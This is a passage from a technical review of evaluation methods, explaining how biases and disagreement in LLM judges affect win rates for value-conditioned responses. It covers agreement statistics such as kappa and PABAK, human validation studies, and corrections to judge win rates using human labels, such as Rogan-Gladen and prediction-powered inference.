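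Taking both responses from the same model does not solve the problem if the judge belongs to that model's family. A related judge will probably find the default response familiar, whereas conditioning makes the model choose words and advice that would otherwise be less likely. The stronger the conditioning, the less familiar the response may become, and this can reverse the ranking of two methods. Take methods A and B from the earlier example, which lead the default by 1.5 and 2. Suppose B changes the text much more than A does, and the judge deducts more for it:

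| Method | Lead over the default | Deduction for unfamiliar text | Win rate without bias | Win rate with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.2 | 81.8% | 78.6% |
| B | 2.0 | 0.9 | 88.1% | 75.0% |

B is the better method, but the biased judge ranks it second. If the reference were a response conditioned on benevolence, both responses would differ from the model's defaults, and more of the deduction would cancel.

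A default response from the judge's model family tends to share the judge's values as well as its familiar wording, so when the default wins too often, a researcher cannot easily tell which bias is responsible. One way to check is to have an unrelated model paraphrase both responses without changing their advice. If the default's advantage shrinks, its wording probably contributed, but if the advantage stays the same, the judge may be reacting to the advice itself.

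A judge can also be related to the model it scores even when their names differ. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained adapters for Llama on advice that GPT-4o had expanded, then had GPT-4o score the logic of the results. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on each other's outputs.

### Two judges, two conclusions in PolyAlign

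Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *PolyAlign* how much can depend on the choice of judge. They trained small models to answer as people would in a given setting, such as open chat or a task-based dialogue, so the target was a human style of response rather than a value. Their most elaborate method, HDPO, learns from preferred and rejected responses and also penalizes text that differs from human responses in the same setting.

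Two models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.3-70B, scored the responses on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the overall scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B in English. The last column gives average human ratings out of 5, which cover responses from all four models in the study:

| Method | Qwen judge | Llama judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 73.1 | 70.8 | 3.75 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 75.4 | 71.5 | 4.50 |
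| Standard preference training | 75.0 | 70.5 | 3.30 |
| Fine-tuning balanced across settings | 78.0 | 73.0 | 4.72 |
| HDPO | 51.2 | 70.5 | 4.81 |

HDPO appears to have badly damaged the model with the Qwen judge, but it made almost no difference with the Llama judge. People rated HDPO highest. Sai Teja and colleagues suggest that general-purpose judges may prefer a familiar assistant style and penalise other valid answers.

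That would fit a taste for familiar text, but the other results complicate this explanation. The Qwen judge gave HDPO 80.7 on Llama-3.2-3B, the highest score of any method for that model. On the larger Qwen2.5-3B, both judges scored HDPO low, at 50.7 and 55.0. A general bias against unfamiliar text does not explain why the two judges disagreed so sharply about one model and much less about the others. A preference for its own model family does not explain it either, since the harsh judge was a Qwen model scoring another Qwen model. The result shows that a single judge can disagree badly with people on conditioned responses, and that a researcher with only one judge would not have noticed.

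### Another family, a panel, or the target values

Using a judge from another model family is the simplest precaution, and it removes the most direct form of self-preference. It works less well against a judge's preference for similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, whether or not they came from the same company. Changing families also does little about values that most models share. The leanings that Kirgis found appeared across most companies, and all six models in EVALUESTEER largely agreed on half of the ten survey questions used to place them. A researcher who replaces a GPT judge with a Gemini judge may therefore see the same lean against achievement or tradition.

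A panel of judges has the same limitation. Suppose judges share an average lean of 0.3 against achievement on the Bradley-Terry scale, and individual judges vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging five independent judges reduces the standard deviation to 0.18, but the shared lean stays at 0.3. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on instruction following, a majority vote of five judges from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Including strong judges mattered more than including many families.

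Russo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A panel of models differed from the commenters' verdicts by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 25 for the best single models. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the panel still differed by about 30 points.

Averaging judges' scores can hide their disagreement. In PolyAlign, the two judges' scores for HDPO average about 61, which describes neither judge's verdict. Reporting each judge's win rate separately would show readers whether the conclusion depends on one of them. Researchers can also leave out any judge related to the model under test.

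Of these remedies, only giving the judge the target value deals with shared values directly. EVALUESTEER suggests keeping the description short and limited to what the dilemma raises, since a full profile brought the best model to only 75%. Russo and colleagues tried something similar for moral verdicts. For each dilemma, they sampled values people tend to cite on that topic and put them in the model's prompt, which they report improved agreement with the human verdicts by 64.3%.

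However, if such a prompt tells the judge to act as someone who puts achievement first, instead of only defining the value, the judge may overrate the blunt "take it" reply as advice, just as a judge with prosocial defaults may underrate it. For logic scores, that instruction could replace one bias with its opposite.

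## How far judges agree with people about values

A researcher can test a judge by asking people the same question. For the promotion dilemma, people would read the definition of achievement and the two answers, then pick the answer that expresses achievement more. Zheng and colleagues ran such a test for general chat and found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters about as often as the voters agreed with each other. Results for values are harder to interpret because people often disagree about values and conditioned responses win most of their comparisons.

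### Percentage agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same answer. It depends heavily on how common each answer is. Suppose a person and a judge compare 100 conditioned responses with their defaults, with no ties:

| | Judge picks conditioned | Judge picks default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks conditioned | 78 | 10 | 88 |
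| Person picks default | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pairs. But a judge that picked the conditioned response every time, without reading anything, would agree with this person on 88. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both had chosen independently while picking each answer at the same rates as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the table, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.88² + 0.12², or 0.789, so kappa is only 0.05. If both had picked the conditioned response in half the pairs, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

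Some researchers regard a low kappa of this kind as an artefact. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts who checked a model's annotations agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct. The study therefore adds a corrected measure, PABAK, which for two possible answers is 2*p*<sub>o</sub> − 1. In the example above, PABAK is 0.60, but the judge that ignores its input would score 0.76.

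*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives more weight to a low kappa. Its three judge models agreed that almost no answers met one of its criteria, but disagreed about which ones did. In a study of conditioning, those few answers could be the ones where the conditioning failed. The judge in the table found only 2 of the 12 failures that the person marked, and neither the 80% nor the PABAK score shows this.

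For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The quadratic version is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}$$

where *o*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of items that one rater scores *i* and the other *j*, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance. A disagreement of one point costs 1 and a disagreement of three points costs 9. Rank correlation, by contrast, ignores the level of the scores. A judge that always scores one point below a person has a rank correlation of 1 with that person and an exact agreement of 0%.

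The choice of measure can change how strong the agreement looks. *Ask or Answer* (2026) compares a judge's scores for replies to health misinformation with the average scores of three human raters. It reports 73% exact agreement after rounding to half points, a rank correlation of 0.72, and 0.55 on Scott's π, a measure similar to kappa.

### Single verdicts and the choice between methods

A judge that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank two methods correctly, provided that its errors do not favour either method. Suppose people prefer method A's responses to the default on 60% of prompts and method B's on 70%:

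| | Verdicts that match people's | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 60% | 70% |
| Judge with random errors | 75% | 55% | 60% |
| Judge whose errors all help A or hurt B | 90% | 70% | 60% |

The judge with more errors ranks the two methods correctly, though it halves the difference between them. The other judge agrees with people on 90% of verdicts but ranks the worse method higher.

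Both patterns have appeared in real data. Brocai and Becker's least consistent judge ranked school texts nearly as well as a much more consistent one, while one of the PolyAlign judges gave its lowest score to the method that people rated highest. Researchers choosing between methods therefore need human verdicts on responses from each one. Even then, a match between the judge's ranking and the human ranking is weak evidence if there are few methods, because two random rankings of three methods match one time in six.

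### The human check of Reflect-Reasoning

Bell and colleagues hired 162 people through Prolific, an online recruitment service, to check their judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Each person was given the same instructions as the judge and five pairs of responses. For each pair, they chose the response that better followed the listed principles or marked the two as similar.

To measure agreement among people, the researchers compared each annotator with the most common answer of the others who saw the same pair. The match rate was 70.7% for general principles, 52.2% for finance and 73.0% for medicine. The judge matched the most common human answer in 78.9%, 75.0% and 73.0% of cases. These two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because the judge's target includes one more person's vote and is therefore less noisy. The comparison between pairs of individuals avoids this problem, and splitting it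 by reference response shows a large difference:

| Principles and reference | Two people agree | Judge and a person agree | Judge and majority agree | Pairs with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, plain prompt | 62.3% | 77.8% | 96.6% | 29 |
| General, prompted revision | 50.5% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 28 |
| Finance, plain prompt | 56.1% | 73.5% | 100% | 17 |
| Finance, prompted revision | 39.8% | 40.0% | 46.7% | 15 |
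| Medicine, plain prompt | 60.4% | 74.4% | 89.5% | 19 |
| Medicine, prompted revision | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 18 |

Across the three sets of principles, the judge agreed with the majority on 62 of 65 pairs when the reference came from a plain prompt, but on only 34 of 61 when the untrained model had been told to revise its draft. The overall agreement rates of 73.0% to 78.9% combine the easier first comparison with the harder second one.

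The high figures also reflect how often the trained model won. On general principles, the human majority preferred it to the plain prompt on all 29 pairs. The judge agreed on 28, but its kappa is 0, and a judge that always chose the trained model would have agreed on all 29. On the harder comparison, always choosing the trained model could have matched the majority on up to 44 of 61 pairs, depending on how many majorities were ties, while Claude matched the majority on 34. These data so far give little reason to trust single verdicts between two carefully revised responses.

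The judge and the human majority did agree that the trained model was better overall. The majority preferred it in 85.3% of comparisons and the judge in 91.3%. Bell and colleagues take this gap as a possible sign of slight bias in the judge. Their pooled table gives 85.1% for the majority because it includes 32 pairs on legal questions that the figure in the text leaves out.

Both figures for people exclude pairs without a single most common answer. If there were 62 pairs for general principles and 40 for each profession, as the study's description suggests, this rule removed 5 general, 8 financial and 3 medical pairs. People were most divided on these pairs, so excluding them probably makes agreement look higher than it was.

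A figure of 85% also does not mean that 85% of individual votes went to the trained model. Taking a majority amplifies a preference. If each voter independently has a 70% chance of preferring a response, a majority of five will prefer it 84% of the time. When each annotation counts as one vote, the trained model's win rate falls, while the judge's hardly changes:

| Principles | People, by majority | Judge, same pairs | People, by vote | Judge, same votes |
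|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.6% | 90.4% | 76.0% | 90.7% |
| Finance | 81.2% | 89.1% | 66.3% | 86.2% |
| Medicine | 83.8% | 94.6% | 75.0% | 93.7% |
| Law | 84.4% | 64.1% | 69.2% | 63.5% |

When human votes are counted by majority, the margins of error for people and the judge overlap in the first three rows. When each vote is counted separately, they do not overlap, and the gap is 15 to 20 points. Bias in the judge could explain this gap, but so could careless voting, which pulls the human win rate towards 50%. Noise in the votes is a less convincing explanation for the legal row, where the judge favoured the trained model much less than the majority did. The judge's errors therefore do not necessarily always favour the method.

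With only 15 to 29 pairs in each condition, most of these estimates are rough. For finance, the margin of error on the majority's preference for the trained model over prompted revision includes 50%. The study also checked responses from only one of the five trained models, which a caption identifies as Tulu-3-8B and the appendix as Olmo-3-7B. The caption is probably right, because the judge gave the trained model an 84% win rate over prompted revision on general principles in this sample, which is close to Tulu's 86.9% in the main results and far from Olmo's 66.8%. Neither model is Qwen, whose responses were by far the longest, so the check gives no direct evidence about the judge's verdicts on Qwen.

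### Ratings of values and of logic

To check their value rater, Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to read ten responses each, half from the default model and half from the two-value prompt. They rated six values per response, three of which were relevant to the dilemma. Across the resulting 3,060 pairs, human and model ratings had a correlation of 0.48. The correlation was slightly higher for responses from the two-value prompt (0.51) than for default ones (0.44).

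Part of this correlation may come from recognising which values the dilemma raised. People rated the relevant values well above the irrelevant ones, so a rater could get a positive correlation from that alone. Comparing two responses on achievement requires finer distinctions, and the overall correlation does not measure that ability separately.

Whether 0.48 is a good result depends on how well people agree with each other. If their individual errors are independent, a judge that knew the shared human rating exactly would still correlate with any one person by only

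$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{\text{human-human}}}$$

The rater would be close to perfect if two people's ratings correlated at 0.25, which would make the ceiling 0.50, but mediocre if they correlated at 0.49, which would make it 0.70. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not report a correlation between people in their study. They cite earlier work that found moderate agreement.

They chose the two-value prompt because it changes style less than steering or training does, so style would be less likely to affect the judgments of people and the rater. They also argue that agreement should be at least as high for their stronger methods, which produce a clearer value signal. That is plausible, but they did not test the rater's agreement with people on the methods with the best results, where unusual wording is more likely to affect its ratings.

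In the human check of the logic scores, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.21 between the GPT-4o judge and a person, and 0.10 between two people. The researchers conclude that the judge agreed with people about twice as strongly as people agreed with each other. The judge and the people also ranked the three tested conditions in the same order.

Both kappas are low, probably in part because human ratings averaged 4.01 out of 5, which leaves little variation for raters to agree about. If we treat weighted kappa as a correlation, a perfect judge would reach about 0.32 with an individual, so the judge's 0.21 is about two thirds of the maximum. This estimate depends heavily on the true agreement between people. If that were 0.05, the judge would be almost at the maximum, and if it were 0.20, the judge would reach less than half of it.

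### Why exceeding human agreement may prove little

Suppose one response in each pair expresses achievement more, and each person identifies it 60% of the time, with independent errors. Two people then agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of pairs. A judge that is right 70% of the time agrees with a person on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, which exceeds human agreement even though the judge is wrong on 30% of pairs. Even a perfect judge would agree with a person on only 60%. If people were right 90% of the time, they would agree with each other on 82% of pairs, and the same 70%-accurate judge would fall well below that, at 66%.

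Errors by people and the judge may also be correlated. If they all tend to rate longer answers as showing more achievement, agreement rises without any gain in accuracy.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison with human agreement into a formal test. For each item, the test draws several human labels, usually three, and replaces one with the judge's label. It compares agreement before and after using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, its label raises disagreement by less than 10%.

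Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and the arithmetic shows why a minimum is necessary. In a panel of three, a judge that answers at random spoils two of the three pairs of raters, so alpha falls to about a third of its value:

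| Agreement among people | With one random judge | Loss | Permitted loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 | Fails |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 | Fails |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 | Passes |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.095 | Passes |

By this calculation, with enough items, a random judge passes whenever human agreement is below about 0.13, as it was for Poole and Jahanbakhsh's logic ratings. Their judge clearly did better than chance, but a pass on such data would not have shown that the judge beat chance.

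Asking a narrower question can raise agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked annotators whether a response committed one specific violation from a rubric. Two people agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, and the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Although the judge fell slightly below human agreement, this result is better evidence for the judge than the result for logic, where it exceeded human agreement.

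People can also agree reasonably well about values when the question is simple. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators picked the main Schwartz value in 1,000 short Russian texts. Two annotators chose the same one of the ten values for 62.4% of texts, a kappa of 0.58. This agreement may not extend to how strongly a text expresses a value. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) reports that earlier researchers labelled values as absent, weak or strong, but merged weak and strong before they found high agreement between models and people. A judge that only detects whether a value is present could do well on that test and still fail to choose between two responses that both express it.

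### Whose agreement counts

Agreement with a group's average can hide large differences within the group. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a model rated Schwartz values in 4,503 posts, each with at least four human labels. Its typical error from the human consensus was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for individual annotators. This supports using a model to estimate what most readers see, but is weaker support for using one to estimate what a particular minority sees. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test on the whole pool while disagreeing with a smaller group, so they propose running the test within each group.

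If a study claims only that a response fits Schwartz's definition of achievement, annotators mainly need to understand the definition and set aside their own preferences, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh told their raters to do. Annotators' training can also matter. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examines a detailed linguistic scheme for classifying evaluative language. A model was more accurate than trainee linguists and about as accurate as a senior researcher, so how good it looks depends on whom it is compared with. Overall agreement was still too low, according to the paper, for either the human or the machine labels to be reliable training data.

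Annotators who judge responses against professional principles should know the profession. The annotators in Bell and colleagues' study were qualified in comparing AI responses but not in finance, where they agreed least. Bell and colleagues recommend checks by domain experts before anyone deploys their method. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a suitable standard for a model that coaches dental hygiene students. Experts grade responses without seeing the judge's scores, and the judge should agree with the experts as well as they agree with each other. DeShong and colleagues have not yet carried out this step.

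To support a claim that the model answers as people who put achievement first would, researchers need those people as annotators. They may notice ambition where others see only practical advice, or reject a response as a caricature that others find convincing. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's participants filled in the questionnaire about their own values, so data of this kind could show whether people who rank achievement highly rate its expression differently from others.

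Culture raises the same problem. Bell and colleagues list as a limitation of the Reflect-Reasoning study that Claude and all the annotators were based in the United States. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used annotators from many language communities to grade answers to riddles. Their agreement on whether an answer was correct ranged from a kappa of 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda, so a pooled figure would not have described either language accurately. Unlike questions about values, riddles have accepted answers. *Whose Values?* (2025) mentions a more relevant dataset, which covers the values behind arguments from four cultures. To test a judge across cultures, researchers would need people from each culture to rate the same responses, and would need to report agreement both within and between groups.

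### The dispute over human labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue against using human labels as the standard because people disagree, overlook errors in long answers, and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. They also estimate that their full set of 19,500 comparisons would cost about $82,000 with human experts and less than $7 with a cheap model.

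They propose instead to test judges for consistency, using two measures that need no human labels. One is the flip rate, and the other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all the verdicts on a question to fit a single ranking.

When 20 graduate students made the same kind of comparison, 14.5% of verdicts on easy pairs changed with the order of the answers, as did 33.2% on hard pairs, where all the answers came from one model. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, were 7.2% and 25.0%. But the researchers gave the two orders to different people so that no one could rely on memory of their earlier answers. The human figures therefore include disagreement between people, while Gemini's measure how often one model contradicts itself. Two people who each applied their own view of achievement consistently would still count as inconsistent whenever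 those views led them to different verdicts.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always picks the longer response would get a perfect score on both measures, because its verdict never changes when the responses are swapped and its verdicts always form a ranking. Still, Feng and colleagues show that, across 13 models, less consistent judges made more errors on two existing benchmarks, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. This is good evidence that the measures are useful for screening judges. However, the correct answers in those benchmarks rest on human judgment, so the argument for doing without human labels partly depends on human judgment.

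Their objection is strongest where a question has an answer that people may miss, such as an error in a long proof. Minimal pairs like SteerEval's provide part of the standard for judging whether a response expresses a value, because the correct answer comes from how the pairs were built rather than from annotators' votes. A judge that fails on them is wrong even if annotators agree with it. Free responses have no built-in answer, so someone has to decide, for example, whether advice to hire a carer counts as serving the user's career or as protecting her father. If informed readers split evenly on that question, a judge that always gives the same answer is more consistent than they are, but it has not discovered a fact that they missed.

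## Correcting a win rate with human labels

Human labels on a sample of pairs show how often the judge agrees with people and which way it errs. A researcher can use this to correct the judge's win rate on a much larger set of pairs that people haven't labelled.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The judge can miss a win that people saw, or report a win where people saw a loss. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that it reports a human-labelled win as a win, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it reports a human-labelled loss as a loss. If θ is the win rate that people would give over all the prompts, the judge's win rate *p* combines the wins it recognises with the losses it mistakes for wins:

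$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Collecting the terms in θ gives *p* = θ(*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1) + (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>), and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for use in medical screening, where the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who are ill.

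Suppose the judge gives achievement-conditioned responses a win rate of 80% over the default on 1,000 dilemmas, and the labelled sample gives *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.90 and *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.50. The corrected rate is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. At that rate, the judge would report 675 of the 750 true wins as wins, along with 125 of the 250 true losses, which adds up to the observed 800. If *q*<sub>0</sub> were 0.70 instead, the corrected rate would be 0.50/0.60, or about 83%. A reader who knows only that the judge is imperfect therefore cannot tell whether 80% is too high or too low.

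### Why the interval widens

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to judge models and give a confidence interval for it. If *n* pairs have only the judge's verdict, and the labelled sample contains *m*<sub>1</sub> wins and *m*<sub>0</sub> losses, the squared standard error is approximately

$$SE^2 = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

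The first term in the numerator is the ordinary sampling error of the judge's win rate. The other two come from estimating *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> from a limited number of labels. Dividing by the denominator makes all three larger.

In the 75% example with 200 labelled pairs (150 wins and 50 losses), an interval that ignores the judge's errors would be 80% plus or minus 2.5 points, which excludes the true value. The corrected interval is 75% plus or minus 14 points. Judging a million more dilemmas would only reduce that margin to about 12.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

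When *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> sum to 1, the judge reports a win equally often whether people saw a win or a loss. Its verdicts contain no information about the true rate, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is slightly above 1, a small change in the reported rate greatly changes the corrected rate. In the earlier table where a judge and a person agreed on 80 of 100 pairs, *q*<sub>1</sub> was 78/88 and *q*<sub>0</sub> was 2/12, for a sum of 1.05. If that judge reports 88% wins on the remaining prompts, the corrected rate is 88%. If it reports 90%, the corrected rate is an impossible 126%.

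Successful conditioning makes *q*<sub>0</sub> especially hard to estimate, because people label few pairs as losses. In the human check of Reflect-Reasoning, the majority never preferred the plain prompt's response on general principles, so *q*<sub>0</sub> cannot be computed. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels of the rarer kind for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find which of the two error rates needs more labels, but a researcher cannot know which pairs people will call losses until those pairs are labelled.

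### Prediction-powered inference

The other correction skips the error rates. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's win rate on the unlabelled pairs and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j-\hat y_j)$$

Here *y* is the human verdict and *ŷ* the judge's, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *m* is the number of labelled pairs. Suppose the judge's win rate is 80% on the 1,000 unlabelled dilemmas. On 200 labelled ones, people pick the conditioned response 146 times (73%) and the judge picks it 156 times (78%). The average of *y* − *ŷ* is −5 points, so the corrected rate is 75%. The labels alone would give 73%, but the judge's win rate was also two points lower on the labelled pairs than on the unlabelled ones, which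 suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly fewer wins.

This adjustment trusts the judge fully on those two points. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the result is the same as the original method's. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 74%. The researcher chooses the λ that makes the interval narrowest, so a poor judge gets a λ near zero and does little harm to the estimate.

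The labelled pairs have to be a random sample. If the researcher sends people only the dilemmas on which the judge's verdict seemed uncertain, the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels no longer represents the other dilemmas. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of this correction to AI evaluation assume that the choice of pairs to label does not depend on earlier preferences, though newer versions relax this assumption.

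Variance formulas from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, make it possible to compare the methods on the same example. The true win rate is 75%, and there are 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled pairs. The margins are for 95% confidence:

| Estimate | *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.50, *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.90 | *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.90, *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.90 |
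|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | 80% ± 2.5 | 70% ± 2.8 |
| Human labels alone | 75% ± 6.0 | 75% ± 6.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 75% ± 13.9 | 75% ± 6.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 75% ± 6.6 | 75% ± 5.2 |
| PPI++ | 75% ± 5.5 | 75% ± 4.3 |

With the weaker judge, only PPI++ does better than using the human labels alone, and the judge's 1,000 verdicts help about as much as 37 extra human labels would. With the better judge, they help about as much as 180 extra labels.

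### Tests on language-model judges

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on public votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per opponent, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same pairs. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. A 90% interval should contain the true win rate in about 90% of the repetitions. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected interval never contained it. The PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time in all six and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide and so ruled out few possible win rates.

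Even with PPI++, the judges' verdicts seem to have added nothing to the precision. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval of roughly 24 to 26 points.

Lee and colleagues similarly found that, if *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the Rogan-Gladen corrected rate can be more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena data met the general form of this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. The correction removed most of the bias in the win rates of six older models, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time.

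Correction did not always improve the ranking of those six models. With 10% of the pairs labelled, it raised the share of trials that recovered the exact human order from 0% to 37% for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it from 86% to 46% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's uncorrected ranking was already good, and noise in the estimated error rates made it worse. With 40% labelled, correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

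The correction matters even when the judge agrees closely with humans. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small constant bias looks significant. Arawjo's software applies prediction-powered corrections to nine common tests and requires at least 15 human labels.

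Arawjo also suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation is 0.19 for the weaker judge in the table and 0.57 for the better one. It would be 0.23 for Poole and Jahanbakhsh's value rater, whose ratings correlated with people's at 0.48, so correcting its scores would save few human labels.

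*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) presents a method meant to make better use of a mediocre judge, which matched human preferences on 68% of pairs. The method trains a classifier to predict which pairs the judge and humans will agree on, and relies on the judge mainly for those pairs.

### Using the correction with another reference response

Labels are expensive, so a researcher who has measured *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> against the default response may want to reuse them when the reference is a rival method. This is risky because the two methods' responses are probably harder to tell apart, so the judge probably makes more mistakes. For example, *q*<sub>1</sub> might be 0.90 and *q*<sub>0</sub> 0.70 against the default, but only 0.70 and 0.60 against the rival. If people prefer the tested method to the rival on 60% of prompts, the judge picks it on 58%.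 Correcting this with the error rates from the default gives 0.28/0.60, or 47%, which wrongly shows the tested method losing, although the uncorrected figure was only two points too low.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If Δ*q*<sub>1</sub> and Δ*q*<sub>0</sub> are the true error-rate figures minus the borrowed ones, then

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1-(1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{q_0^{\text{borrowed}}+q_1^{\text{borrowed}}-1}$$

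In the example, this is (−0.12 + 0.04)/0.60, or −13 points. The denominator is smaller for a weaker judge, so the same mismatch causes a larger error.

Fiedler tested borrowing the judge's error rates between two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge read each model's reasoning on exam questions, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct one. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with Qwen's error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with labels for each model got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, and its interval just missed the true value. *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so the researcher could have seen in advance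 that borrowing was risky. In mathematics, the difference between these values was not statistically significant, yet borrowing produced a clear lead for Qwen where the models were almost equal.

No test here applied error rates measured with one reference response to another, so extending Fiedler's result to references is an inference. Chen and colleagues' data support it, because they tested Claude against several opponents and the judge's error rates varied. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, *q*<sub>0</sub> was 0.74 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 against Qwen3-235B. If these estimates were exact, using the Flash error rates to correct the Qwen comparison would turn a true win rate of 45% into 84%. Each estimate rests on fewer than 30 labels, so part of the difference may be chance. People rated all three opponents about as good as Claude, so closeness in quality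 alone does not explain the rest. Closeness probably did matter in the human check of Reflect-Reasoning, where the judge agreed with people much less often when the reference was a revised draft.

Prediction-powered inference carries over to a new reference even less well, because the average difference depends on the true win rate as well as on the judge's errors. Suppose a judge has *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.90 and *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.70 against every reference. When the human win rate is 75%, the judge's two kinds of error cancel and the average difference is zero. Against a closer reference, where the human win rate is 50%, the judge's win rate is 60%. Reusing the correction of zero leaves the estimate 10 points too high, whereas Rogan-Gladen would give 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, but its advantage disappears if the error rates change too. The safe course is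 to label a new random sample for each reference response.

### Ties and divided annotators

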